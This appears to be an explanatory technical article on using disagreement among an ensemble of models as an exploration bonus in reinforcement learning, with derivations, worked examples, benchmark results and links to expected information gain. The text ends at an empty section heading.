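# Ensemble disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty in exploration

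## What problem is ensemble disagreement meant to solve?

Ensemble disagreement estimates how much a learning system does not know about its surroundings. The system trains several models on the same prediction task and compares their outputs. Where the outputs differ widely, the training data are not enough to determine the answer. Researchers use this disagreement to direct exploration in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent gives itself a reward for going where its models disagree.

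At each time step $t$, an agent receives an observation $x_t$, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, picks an action $a_t$, and the environment returns the next observation $x_{t+1}$. Together, $x_t$, $a_t$ and $x_{t+1}$ form a transition. From the transitions it has collected, the agent can learn a dynamics model, a function $f$ that predicts the next state, or features of it, from the current state and action.

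The reward usually comes from outside the agent, such as a game score or a point for reaching the exit of a maze. Trial and error works well when such rewards are frequent. When they are rare, an agent that starts out acting at random may never receive one, so it has nothing to learn from. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents with only that reward did not find the goal in any trial. Agents that also had an intrinsic reward typically learned to reach it every time.

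An intrinsic reward, or bonus, is a reward that the agent computes for itself. The agent then maximises a sum,

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{ext}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{int}},$$

in which $\beta$ sets the weight of the bonus against the outside reward. Where there is no outside reward at all, the bonus is all the agent has to go on.

The simplest exploration bonus is a reward based on visit counts, such as $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a state. This suits a board with a few hundred positions but is of little use with camera images, because an agent will then visit most states at most once, as Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*.

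### The prediction-error bonus

A bonus that does scale to images pays the agent for the mistakes of its own dynamics model:

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\phi$ turns an observation into a shorter list of features, or leaves it unchanged ($\phi(x) = x$) if the model predicts raw observations. The reasoning is that a model predicts badly where it has seen few similar examples, so a large error indicates that an observation is unfamiliar. As the agent collects more data like it, the error and the reward shrink, which leaves larger rewards in less familiar places. This works surprisingly well in video games. Burda and colleagues ran agents on the bonus alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. With one choice of features, the agents scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games.

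Atari games contain little randomness, though, and the bonus fails when outcomes are random. Suppose one of the agent's actions flips a fair coin, and the next observation is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A model with unlimited data will learn to predict 0.5, which minimizes the expected squared error. The error is then $(1-0.5)^2 = 0.25$ on heads and $(0-0.5)^2 = 0.25$ on tails. The agent therefore keeps receiving a bonus of 0.25 for every flip, even though the model has nothing left to learn about the coin.

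The same thing holds for any random outcome $y$ and any prediction $m$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-m)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}(y) + \big(m - \mathbb{E}[y]\big)^2 .$$

The bonus rewards the agent for both terms, but training removes only the second, which is the model's own error. The first is a property of the coin.

This can badly distort behaviour. Suppose the same environment has a door that responds in a fixed way the model does not yet know, and the model's error is 1 on the first try and halves on each later one. However often the agent tries the door, it will collect a total bonus of less than 2. If it discounts future reward by a factor of 0.99 per step, flipping the coin forever is worth $0.25/(1-0.99) = 25$. The policy that maximises the bonus therefore ignores the door and flips the coin.

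Replacing squared error with another measure of surprise does not help. If the model outputs probabilities and the bonus is $-\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)$, the average bonus under a perfect model is still the entropy of the transition, which is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for a fair coin. As Burda and colleagues point out, the agent will therefore seek out the transitions with the highest entropy.

This problem was known well before 2018. Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding a controller for mismatches between its model and reality, but in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) he objected that in a non-deterministic environment the controller would focus on the inherently unpredictable parts. He instead rewarded changes in the model's reliability, so that a coin toss yields no reward once the model stops getting better at predicting it. In a small world of 100 states with partly random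 reactions, the model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster with this method than with random search. Measuring improvement has proved computationally demanding with large networks, which is one reason researchers looked for other signals. More recently, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) proposes a version of the method with a second network that predicts the model's earlier error.

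### The noisy TV

The standard example of this failure is a television showing static. Each frame is unpredictable, so an agent that earns reward for prediction error does best by staying in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives "stochastic trap" as another name for it.

Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment by putting a TV in their nine-room maze and giving the agent an extra action that changed the TV to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if the run was long enough, so the TV did not trap every agent permanently, at least in a maze that also held an external reward.

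One popular remedy for noise works only when the agent doesn't cause the noise. It learns the features $\phi$ by training a network to infer, from two successive observations, which action the agent took between them. If a TV shows static regardless of what the agent does, the static doesn't help the network infer the action, so the features can leave it out. But if the agent can set off the noise by pressing a button on a remote control, the change on the screen helps reveal the action, so training encourages the features to keep it. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) give this failure as one motive for their own method in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*.

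Prediction error can stay high even without strict randomness. Pathak and colleagues describe a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. The keys follow ordinary mechanics, but predicting where each one will end up is so hard that the error stays high, and the arm may keep playing with them and never try another object. The same thing happens when a model is too simple for its task or an agent cannot see some relevant part of the environment.

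### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The trouble with prediction error is that it lumps together two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is due to the agent's lack of knowledge, and suitable data could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty, or irreducible noise, is the unpredictability that remains however much data the agent gathers, given what it can observe. (Defining the two by what data could remove is convenient, though not beyond dispute.)

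Flipping a coin of unknown bias involves both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Before the first flip, the agent knows neither the bias nor the result. After ten thousand flips, it knows the bias almost exactly, so little epistemic uncertainty remains, but the next flip may be as hard to predict as the first. An exploration bonus should reward the early flips and then stop.

A single model's error cannot separate the two parts because it is one number that combines them. One alternative is to choose a prediction task that contains no noise. In random network distillation, the method of the second 2018 paper, Burda and colleagues train a network to predict the output of another, fixed and randomly initialised network for the current observation. The right answer is therefore a deterministic function of the input. Ensembles keep the original task of predicting what the environment will do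 next, but add more predictors. Despite both approaches, Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem.

### Asking a committee

An ensemble is a set of models, called members, trained on the same task. Their disagreement is the spread of their predictions for one state and action, usually the variance. Identical members would never disagree, so training has to make them differ. Pathak and colleagues use five members, starting each from different random weights and training each on its own bootstrap sample, a random resample of the data drawn with replacement.

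The bootstrap should make members differ where data are thin, because each member trains on a different resample. When $n$ transitions are drawn with replacement from the original $n$, any particular transition is missing with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 37% for large $n$. If the agent has tried an action only once in some place, the chance that all five members train on that transition is about $0.63^5$, or 10%. Most of the time, some members train on it while others have to extrapolate. After a few hundred tries, all five train on much the same evidence about that action.

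Researchers used disagreement to choose training examples before they used it for exploration. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky studied a learner that can choose which examples a teacher labels. They trained several "students" on the same labelled data, then queried an input that half of the students classified as positive and half as negative. In their simplest case, the teacher holds a secret number between 0 and 1, and each answer tells the learner whether its query is above or below that number. Ten random queries leave an interval with an expected length of $2/12$, or about 0.17, because more and more of them fall where the answer is already certain. Ten queries that each halve the remaining interval leave $1/1024$. A committee whose members guess at random within the remaining interval approximates this halving, and larger committees approximate it more closely.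 The learner's error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of queries when they are random, but exponentially when a committee chooses them. In a follow-up, *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) showed that a committee of two achieves an exponential fall if the information gained per query stays above some positive bound.

The guessing game differs from exploration in two ways. The learner in the game can ask about any number, while an exploring agent has to reach a place to learn about it, and so needs a policy that gets it there. The more serious difference is noise. Seung and colleagues considered only yes-or-no rules that some student could match perfectly, and their teacher always gives the same answer to the same question, so disagreement in their committee could only come from missing data. Their results therefore support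 using disagreement to choose informative questions, but provide no evidence that it is unaffected by random outcomes such as coin flips.

*Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2019) traces its method, MAX, to a framework that Schmidhuber developed from 1997 on. In that framework, two modules, called the left brain and the right brain, jointly design experiments and bet on the results. They run an experiment only if both accept the procedure and predict different outcomes, and the winner then takes reward from the loser. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022) gives the example of a bet on whether storage cell 15 will contain the value 5 if a certain program runs until it halts itself. The winner receives 1 and the loser −1.

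Unlike the prediction-error bonus, these stakes give no expected reward for a fair coin, because neither module can predict it better than the other. Each module's expected profit from a bet on the coin is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot (-1) = 0$. A module can expect a profit only where it has learned something that the other has not, and that profit disappears once the other learns it.

MAX also compares rival predictions, but its models don't bet on them. Instead, a separate learner seeks out the places where the predictions conflict. Shyam and colleagues argue that noise confuses all the models in the same way, so it doesn't make them disagree. Pathak and colleagues similarly argue that, given enough samples, every member of the ensemble will learn to predict the mean of a random outcome. For a fair coin coded as 0 or 1, every member would then output 0.5, and the variance between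 their predictions would be zero while the squared error of each stayed at 0.25.

The claim is that the members of an ensemble disagree where the agent lacks data and agree where it has plenty, even if the outcome is random. An agent that receives a bonus for this disagreement should keep exploring what it can still learn and ignore outcomes that stay random, such as a coin flip or a noisy television.

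## How does variance across several models become a reward?

Pathak and colleagues turned the committee idea into a working exploration method in 2019. Their agent has an ensemble of five models and is rewarded for exploring by an amount equal to the variance of the models' predictions.

### The algorithm step by step

Training runs in rounds:

1. The agent follows its current policy for a stretch of time, known as a rollout, and records every transition.
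2. It passes each state and action from the rollout through all five members. The variance of their outputs becomes the reward for that step.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of this reward.
4. Each member trains on its own bootstrap sample of the transitions, and the next round starts.

Pathak and colleagues adjust the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that makes well-rewarded actions more likely but limits how far the policy can change in one update.

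The members predict the features $\phi(x_{t+1})$ of the next image instead of its raw pixels. For video games and mazes, $\phi$ is a network with random weights that never change. For experiments with a real robot, it is ResNet-18, an image classifier pretrained on a large collection of labelled photographs. A fixed $\phi$ gives the members a stable target. If the features changed during training, the members might start to disagree about places they had already learned to predict.

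Member $i$, with weights $\theta_i$ and bootstrap sample $D_i$, learns by minimising its squared error:

$$\min_{\theta_i} \sum_{(x_t, a_t, x_{t+1}) \in D_i} \lVert f_{\theta_i}(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2 .$$

The paper prints this error without the square, but it describes the training as maximum likelihood, which means least squares if the errors are Gaussian with a fixed variance. The claim that all members converge on the mean of a random outcome depends on the square. Under absolute error, every guess between 0 and 1 has the same expected error for a fair coin coded as 0 or 1, so well-trained members could settle on different guesses.

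With $k$ members and an average prediction $\bar f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_j f_{\theta_j}$, the reward is

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert f_{\theta_i}(x_t, a_t) - \bar f(x_t, a_t) \rVert^2 .$$

Suppose five members predict a single feature, and for some action their predictions are 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9. The average is 1.0, and the squared deviations from it are 0, 0.04, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.10. Dividing by 5 gives a reward of 0.02. The agent then tries the action several times, and the members train on the results. Their predictions are now 1.00, 1.01, 0.99, 1.00 and 1.00, and the reward has dropped to 0.00004, which is 500 times smaller than before.

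Some programs divide by $k-1$ instead of $k$, as statisticians do when they estimate a variance from a sample. With five members, this multiplies every reward by 1.25, so the first reward becomes 0.025 and the same action still earns the most. But it changes the weight of the bonus relative to an outside reward, unless $\beta$ changes to compensate.

The same goes for the number of features. The formula above sums the variances of all the features, whereas *InDRiVE* (2025), which applies disagreement to autonomous driving, averages them. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also averages them, but otherwise stays close to the 2019 method, using five models and the variance of their next-state predictions.

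### Training the policy by direct gradients

A disagreement bonus compares the ensemble members' predictions only with each other. The members train on the next observation $x_{t+1}$, but the reward formula doesn't include it, so the agent can compute the bonus for an action it has never taken. With a prediction-error bonus, the agent must act first, because the bonus compares a prediction with what happened.

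The disagreement bonus comes from the agent's own neural networks, so the agent can differentiate it and train its policy faster than with PPO. With PPO, the reward is a black box, and the agent has to try different actions to find out which earn more.

Suppose an action is a single number $a$, such as how hard a robot arm pushes, and two ensemble members predict $f_1 = 2a$ and $f_2 = a$. Their average is $1.5a$, and each prediction is $0.5a$ away from it, so the variance, which serves as the reward, is $0.25a^2$. Its derivative is $0.5a$, so at $a = 1$ the agent can calculate, without pushing anything, how much the reward would rise if it pushed slightly harder.

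For $k$ members and actions with several components, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial a} = \frac{2}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(\frac{\partial f_{\theta_i}}{\partial a}\right)^{\!\top} \big(f_{\theta_i} - \bar f\,\big).$$

(The derivative of $\bar f$ drops out because the deviations from an average sum to zero.) The chain rule then carries this gradient from the action back to the policy's weights $\theta_P$.

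Pathak and colleagues write the resulting method as two problems that the agent solves in alternation:

$$\min_{\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert f_{\theta_i}(x_t, a_t) - x_{t+1} \rVert_2$$

$$\max_{\theta_P} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert f_{\theta_i}(x_t, a_t) - \bar f(x_t, a_t) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{with } a_t = \pi(x_t; \theta_P).$$

The members learn to predict and the policy $\pi$ learns to find disagreement, each while the other is frozen. If the members were not frozen while the policy learned, the agent could raise its reward by pushing their predictions apart, without going anywhere new.

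Computing a gradient requires actions that can vary smoothly. When actions are continuous, the policy outputs a single action, and the agent occasionally takes a random one instead. For discrete actions such as button presses, Pathak and colleagues use a "straight-through" estimator, which executes the discrete choice but computes the gradient as if the choice were continuous.

The main limitation is that the objective covers only one step. Suppose the agent is at the start of a corridor it knows well, ten steps from an unexplored room where the bonus is 0.02. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the room is worth about $0.02 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.018$ to the agent, so PPO can train it to go there. The models don't disagree about the corridor, so the one-step gradient doesn't push the agent to walk down it.

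The agent could look further ahead by feeding each predicted state back into the models. Pathak and colleagues describe this extension but leave it to future work because long chains of predictions from images were hard to learn. MAX and Plan2Explore, which a later section explains, do plan over several steps.

### Tests in games

Disagreement is meant to help with noise, but it also has to explore well where there is little noise. Pathak and colleagues therefore tested it first on ordinary Atari games, in which almost the only randomness is where the player appears after a reset. They trained the agents on intrinsic reward alone and used the game score only to judge exploration. In most of the games, disagreement matched or slightly outperformed the best prediction-error methods.

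One of two variants in the same experiments replaces the ensemble with a single network that uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network each time it makes a prediction. Repeated predictions therefore differ, and their spread serves as the reward. This takes less computation than training five models, but it did worse than the ensemble in versions of the games with random controls. Pathak and colleagues suggest that dropout may not capture uncertainty well in practice.

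The other variant keeps the five models but rewards the variance of their errors instead of the variance of their predictions. It did much worse, even in the near-deterministic games. If the correct value is 1.0 and two models predict 0.8 and 1.2, both are wrong by 0.2, so the variance of their errors is zero and the agent gets no reward, even though the models disagree. The variance of their predictions is 0.04. With many features there are even more ways to be equally wrong, because all predictions at the same distance from the truth have the same error. This variant also needs to know the true outcome, so it can't use the direct gradient.

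Pathak and colleagues tested the direct gradient on Enduro, a racing game in which the agent mostly has to react to cars just ahead. They combined the gradient with PPO, which handled longer-term effects, and the agent learned faster than with PPO alone.

### Tests on robot arms

Robots are a harder test because every trial takes real time. Pathak and colleagues used a robot arm at a table with objects on it, along with a camera that recorded depth. For each action, the policy chose one of $224 \times 224$ points in the image, one of 16 angles, and whether to grasp or push. Most of the resulting 1.6 million or so possible actions touch nothing. This kind of task suits a one-step objective because a single well-aimed action is enough to affect an object.

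The first experiment used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with a single object on the table. Success was measured by how often the arm touched the object, but this measure was not part of the agent's reward. With direct gradients, the agent learned to touch the object roughly ten times faster than with REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates gradients from sampled actions and their rewards. Both agents had the same disagreement bonus, so the gain came from how the policy learned.

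The real robot was a Sawyer arm with seven joints. It practised with 20 objects, three at a time, and learned to interact with them in fewer than 1,000 tries. In a test on 10 objects it had never seen, the robot used the policy saved after 700 interactions and touched an object in about 67% of its actions. The rate was 17% for a random policy and 1% for an agent that used REINFORCE to maximise a prediction-error bonus.

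Each policy took only 80 steps in the test, so 67% is about 54 touches, 17% about 14, and 1% a single one. If the steps were independent, a 95% interval around 67% would run from roughly 57% to 77%, and luck during the test couldn't explain the lead over the random policy. But the steps were not fully independent, because the researchers reset the table only after every ten. They also tested only one saved policy per method, so the figures don't show how much the result would vary if the robot learned from scratch again.

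The comparison with curiosity is harder to interpret. The successful robot differed in both its bonus and how its policy was trained, and the simulation had already shown that direct gradients alone can make a tenfold difference. The robot trained with curiosity also did far worse than random, which suggests that its training failed. So the robot test is good evidence that disagreement with direct gradients works on a short task, but it provides little evidence on whether disagreement is a better bonus than prediction error.

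### A baseline in later comparisons

Researchers have since used the 2019 method as a standard point of comparison. In tests without added noise its record is mixed.

The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*; Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) was the broadest early test. It compared eight exploration methods using the same underlying learning algorithm, changing only the intrinsic reward. An agent first explored for up to 2 million steps without outside reward, then had 100,000 steps to learn a task. The agent controlled a two-legged walker, a quadruped or a Jaco robot arm, and observed either exact coordinates or camera images.

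The table gives average scores over ten runs after the full 2 million steps of exploration. ICM, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, is a prediction-error bonus that uses the action-inferring features described earlier, and RND is random network distillation.

| Task | Observations | No exploration phase | ICM | RND | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | coordinates | 748 | 713 | 828 | 782 |
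| Quadruped, walk | coordinates | 229 | 143 | 826 | 721 |
| Jaco, reach bottom left | coordinates | 72 | 106 | 101 | 134 |
| Walker, walk | images | 141 | 274 | 321 | 424 |
| Quadruped, walk | images | 151 | 231 | 294 | 145 |
| Jaco, reach bottom left | images | 23 | 72 | 39 | 106 |

When agents observed coordinates, disagreement raised the quadruped's scores on all four of its tasks to between 2.1 and 3.1 times the scores without exploration. When they observed images, it didn't help the quadruped on any of those tasks, though it was the best of the eight methods on every walker task. This may be because agents in this benchmark learn their image features while they explore, whereas Pathak and colleagues kept theirs fixed. Laskin and colleagues point to feature learning as a weakness of most of the methods they tested.

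More exploration didn't always help. When it learned from coordinates, the walker scored 911 for walking after 100,000 steps of exploring for disagreement and 782 after 2 million.

No method solved the benchmark or led in every setting. The ranking on images is open to interpretation. Laskin and colleagues name ICM as the leader, while *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) treats disagreement as the best of the original methods. The 2022 paper also shows how much results depend on the rest of the agent. Its own agent learns a world model and explores with a different bonus, and it scored 959 on the walker's walking task and 816 on the quadruped's.

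Newer bonuses outperform disagreement on many of these tasks. In *Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which adds a hopping robot to the benchmark, disagreement scored below RND on every walker and quadruped task but above it on every Jaco task. Contrastive Intrinsic Control, a method that learns a set of distinct skills, beat disagreement on 11 of the 16 tasks but lost on all four hopper tasks.

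Prediction error can also outperform disagreement when the environment has no noise. *ARM-FM* (2025) compared ICM, RND and disagreement on DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent has to find a key and open a door, and ICM consistently performed best. This doesn't contradict the case for disagreement, because a predictable world has no random outcomes to keep the prediction-error bonus high.

Some of the variation between studies comes from details of the code. In *RLeXplore*, Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) reimplemented eight intrinsic rewards and found that nearly all of them needed rescaling. The raw disagreement bonus worked best in Super Mario Bros., but on DoorKey it worked best to rescale each batch of rewards so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1.

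This kind of rescaling makes the bonus measure relative disagreement, so it no longer shrinks as the models' predictions converge. Even if the largest disagreement in a batch is 0.00004, it becomes a reward of 1, and the agent still goes wherever the predictions differ most.

Yuan and colleagues also compared their version with the original code on five difficult Atari games, in which the controls sometimes repeated the previous action. Their version averaged about 1,500 points and the original about 100. The gap is hard to interpret because the paper gives the original's training length as 1 million frames in one place and 100 million in another. Most of the 1,500 average also comes from Seaquest, where their agent scored 6,577, while it scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge.

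A 2026 comparison points to a weakness in the reward. The members don't change during a rollout, so an agent that visits a spot with a disagreement of 0.02 ten times collects the full bonus each time, 0.2 in total, even if one visit would have provided most of the information available there. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the part of each step's disagreement that earlier steps in the same rollout already account for.

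They tested this correction against Plan2Explore, which applies the ordinary disagreement bonus inside a world model. Both agents used the same ensemble and the same training, so only the reward differed. On a noise-free grid world with a chain of seven rooms, the corrected bonus led to about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore over the course of training. On another, in which the agent has to find a key along a corridor, Plan2Explore was behind for most of training, but the confidence intervals overlapped by the end. In a third, a maze with blocked doors, the most successful method was APT, which rewards the agent for reaching states unlike those it has already seen and does not measure disagreement. It had roughly twice as many successes as the corrected bonus.

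## When does disagreement measure expected information gain?

Disagreement is a proxy for how much the agent would learn from its next step, which it can't observe directly. In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring the value of an experiment by the information it yields on average. Under some assumptions, ranking options by disagreement gives the same order as ranking them by Lindley's measure.

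### Expected information gain

Let $\theta$ stand for the true dynamics of the environment, which the agent doesn't know. Its belief $p(\theta)$ gives every candidate a probability based on the data so far. The agent takes an action and sees the next state $x'$, and Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one, $p(\theta \mid x')$. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

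$$\text{IG}(x') = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid x') \,\Vert\, p(\theta)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid x')}\left[\log \frac{p(\theta \mid x')}{p(\theta)}\right].$$

If the observation doesn't change the agent's belief, the gain is zero. Before acting, the agent doesn't know $x'$, so it averages the gain over the next states it considers possible. This average, $G$, is the expected information gain, which equals the mutual information between the next state and the dynamics.

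Computed this way, $G$ is expensive, because the agent would have to update its belief separately for every possible next state. Bayes' rule provides a shortcut. Since

$$\frac{p(\theta \mid x')}{p(\theta)} = \frac{p(x' \mid \theta)}{p(x')},$$

the agent can replace the ratio of beliefs with a ratio of predictions. Averaging the logarithm over both $\theta$ and $x'$ gives

$$G = H\big[p(x')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, H\big[p(x' \mid \theta)\big],$$

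where the entropy $H$ is the average of $-\log p$, and $p(x')$ is the average of the candidates' predictions. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the next state. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the agent knew the true dynamics, so it is the aleatoric part. Subtracting it leaves the epistemic part.

The same quantity also measures disagreement. Grouping the terms by candidate gives

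$$G = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x' \mid \theta) \,\Vert\, p(x')\big),$$

the average distance of each candidate's prediction from the average prediction. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With an ensemble of $K$ equally weighted members that predict the distributions $p_1, \dots, p_K$, it becomes

$$G = H\Big[\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_i p_i\Big] - \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_i H[p_i].$$

Shyam and colleagues use this form in MAX for environments with a finite number of states. Like the variance bonus, it depends only on the members' current predictions.

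### Two members and a coin

Suppose an ensemble has two members, and each predicts the probability that a coin will land heads. If both predict 0.5, their average is also 0.5. The entropy of the average prediction is 1 bit, and the average entropy of the two predictions is also 1 bit, so the expected information gain is $1 - 1 = 0$. The outcome is uncertain, but observing it can't help the agent choose between the members because both gave it the same probability.

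If one member predicts 0 and the other 1, the average is again 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. But each member's own prediction has zero entropy, so a single flip will show which member is right, and the gain is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit.

The variance of the two predictions is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so disagreement and information gain rank the cases in the same order. They don't always do so. A pair of members that predict 0.4 and 0.6 has the same variance, 0.01, as a pair that predict 0 and 0.2, but the gain is about 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.11 bits for the second. In the second pair, a single head would rule out the member that predicted 0. In the first, either result is nearly as likely under one member as under the other, so the agent would need many flips to tell them apart.

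### Gaussian predictions

Suppose the next value of some continuous state feature is $y = m + \varepsilon$, where $m$ is the true mean and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance $s$. The agent's belief about $m$ is Gaussian with variance $v$. The variance $v$ is the epistemic uncertainty, which the ensemble's variance is supposed to estimate, and $s$ is the aleatoric uncertainty.

A Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ has entropy $\tfrac12 \ln(2\pi e \sigma^2)$. The agent's overall prediction has variance $s + v$, because the two sources of uncertainty are independent. If it knew $m$, the variance would be $s$. The expected gain is therefore

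$$G = \tfrac12 \ln\big(2\pi e (s+v)\big) - \tfrac12 \ln(2\pi e s) = \tfrac12 \ln\left(1 + \frac{v}{s}\right).$$

Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. When $v = s$, the expected information gain from the next observation is about 0.35 nats, or half a bit.

The gain depends only on the ratio $v/s$. If $s is the same everywhere, ranking states and actions by $v$ is the same as ranking them by $G$. If $s$ varies, the two rankings can differ. Suppose a wheeled robot can practise on a smooth floor, where $v = 0.04$ and $s = 0.01$, or on loose gravel, where $v = 0.09$ and $s = 0.9$. Disagreement is more than twice as high on the gravel. But one observation gives $\tfrac12\ln 5 \approx 0.80$ nats on the floor and $\tfrac12 \ln 1.1 \approx 0.05$ nats on the gravel, about 17 times less. There is more uncertainty to reduce on the gravel, but each observation there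 is too noisy to reduce it much.

With one feature, constant noise is enough to make disagreement and expected information gain rank actions the same way. With several independent features, the total gain is a sum of logarithms, which can rank actions differently from a sum of variances. Suppose there are two features, each with $s = 1$. An action with variances of 3 and 3 has a total variance of 6 and a gain of 1.39 nats, while one with variances of 8 and 0 has a total variance of 8 and a gain of 1.10 nats. Compared with total variance, information gain gives less weight to large uncertainty about one feature and more to moderate uncertainty about several.

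### From ensemble variance to information gain

An agent with a handful of neural networks has neither an exact belief nor a known $v$. Treating the variance of the networks' predictions as information gain takes three assumptions:

- The members behave like random samples from the agent's belief about the dynamics, given the data.
- The noise has the same variance for every state and action.
- The variance of the members' means can replace the entropy of their combined prediction.

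*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Plan2Explore, states all three in some form. It starts from mutual information and represents the agent's belief as $K$ equally weighted points, one per ensemble member. Each member predicts a Gaussian with a fixed variance, so the average entropy of the members' predictions is constant. Maximising information gain therefore means maximising the entropy of the combined prediction, a mixture of $K$ Gaussians. This entropy has no convenient formula, so the paper uses the variance of the members' means instead, because the mixture spreads out as the means move apart. It describes the result as an approximation of information gain.

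#### Members as samples

The derivation supports this assumption least of the three. Sekar and colleagues justify the ensemble mainly by its practical success in earlier work. Shyam and colleagues also assume that all members fit the data equally well, so they give each the same weight. Plou, Murillo and Martinez-Cantin (2024), in *Active Exploration in Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*, acknowledge that ensemble members are not strictly samples from the full belief, although random starting weights can help them cover several distinct explanations of the data.

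#### Fixed noise

Sekar and colleagues add that their method still applies when the noise varies between states, and that it then measures the information gained about the mean prediction. The agent does learn about the mean, but how much it learns still depends on the noise. In the robot example, both gains are about the mean, and the ensemble's variance still ranks them in the wrong order.

The remark also implies that the bonus ignores everything about a prediction except its mean. Suppose one member predicts 0 with certainty, while another predicts −1 or 1 with equal probability. Both predictions have a mean of 0, so the variance of the means is zero. But one observation would show which member is right, so the information gain is one bit. An agent that explores by the variance of means therefore gets no bonus for learning how noisy a place is.

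In some environments the noise varies too little to matter. For a simulated robot arm, Plou and colleagues trained models that could learn a different noise level for each state and action. They found that the noise varied negligibly compared with the other terms, so they treated it as constant when calculating the bonus.

#### Variance instead of mixture entropy

An observation can yield at most $\log K$ of information about a mixture of $K$ equally weighted members, because at best it identifies one of them. For two members this limit is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. If the noise variance $s$ is 1 and the two predictions are 20 apart, the variance of the predictions is 100 and the gain is already almost exactly 0.69. Moving the predictions 40 apart raises the variance to 400 but leaves the gain at 0.69. But when the predictions are close together compared with the noise, the gain is approximately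 $v/2s$, which is proportional to the variance $v$.

Plou and colleagues avoid the mixture by replacing it with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. Assuming constant noise, they arrive at a bonus based on $\log \lvert V \rvert$, where $V$ is the covariance matrix of the members' means and $\lvert V \rvert$ is its determinant. (They print a minus sign in front, although the entropy of a Gaussian rises with its variance.) $\log \lvert V \rvert$ ranks actions exactly as the variance does when there is only one feature, and with several it also depends on whether the members' predictions differ in many directions or only one. But five members can differ in at most four independent directions, so with five or more features the determinant is zero unless the formula also includes the noise.

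In *Ready Policy One*, Ball, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2020) also fit a single Gaussian, but to the members' reward predictions. They argue that the agent should seek high variance because a Gaussian's entropy rises with its variance. This argument covers only the first term of $G$. It gives the right ranking if the noise is constant, but it has no noise term that would show when the noise varies.

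A result in *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* (Steck and Jaakkola, 2002) explains why variance may sometimes work better than the exact gain of a small ensemble. Steck and Jaakkola studied how a committee of models should choose experiments on gene networks. They point out that the limit on the Jensen–Shannon divergence becomes a serious problem when there are many separate things to learn. The answers to ten independent yes-or-no questions can carry 10 bits of information, but the divergence for a committee of five is at most 2.3 bits. For the gains to add up over $L$ independent parts, the committee needs at least $2^L$ members, or 1,024 for ten parts.

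Steck and Jaakkola propose using the average KL divergence between pairs of members instead. They show that it is never smaller than the information gain and that it adds up correctly even with two members. For Gaussian predictions with equal noise, this measure turns out to be the disagreement bonus in different units. The divergence between two members with means $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ is $(\mu_i - \mu_j)^2 / 2s$, and its average over all pairs, counting each member's pairing with itself, is

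$$\frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{i,j} \frac{(\mu_i - \mu_j)^2}{2s} = \frac{v}{s},$$

where $v$ is now the variance of the members' means. With constant noise, the variance is therefore an upper bound on the gain, up to a fixed factor. It overstates large disagreements, but it can register uncertainty about many features at once, which the exact gain of five members can't.

### What the 2025 analysis adds

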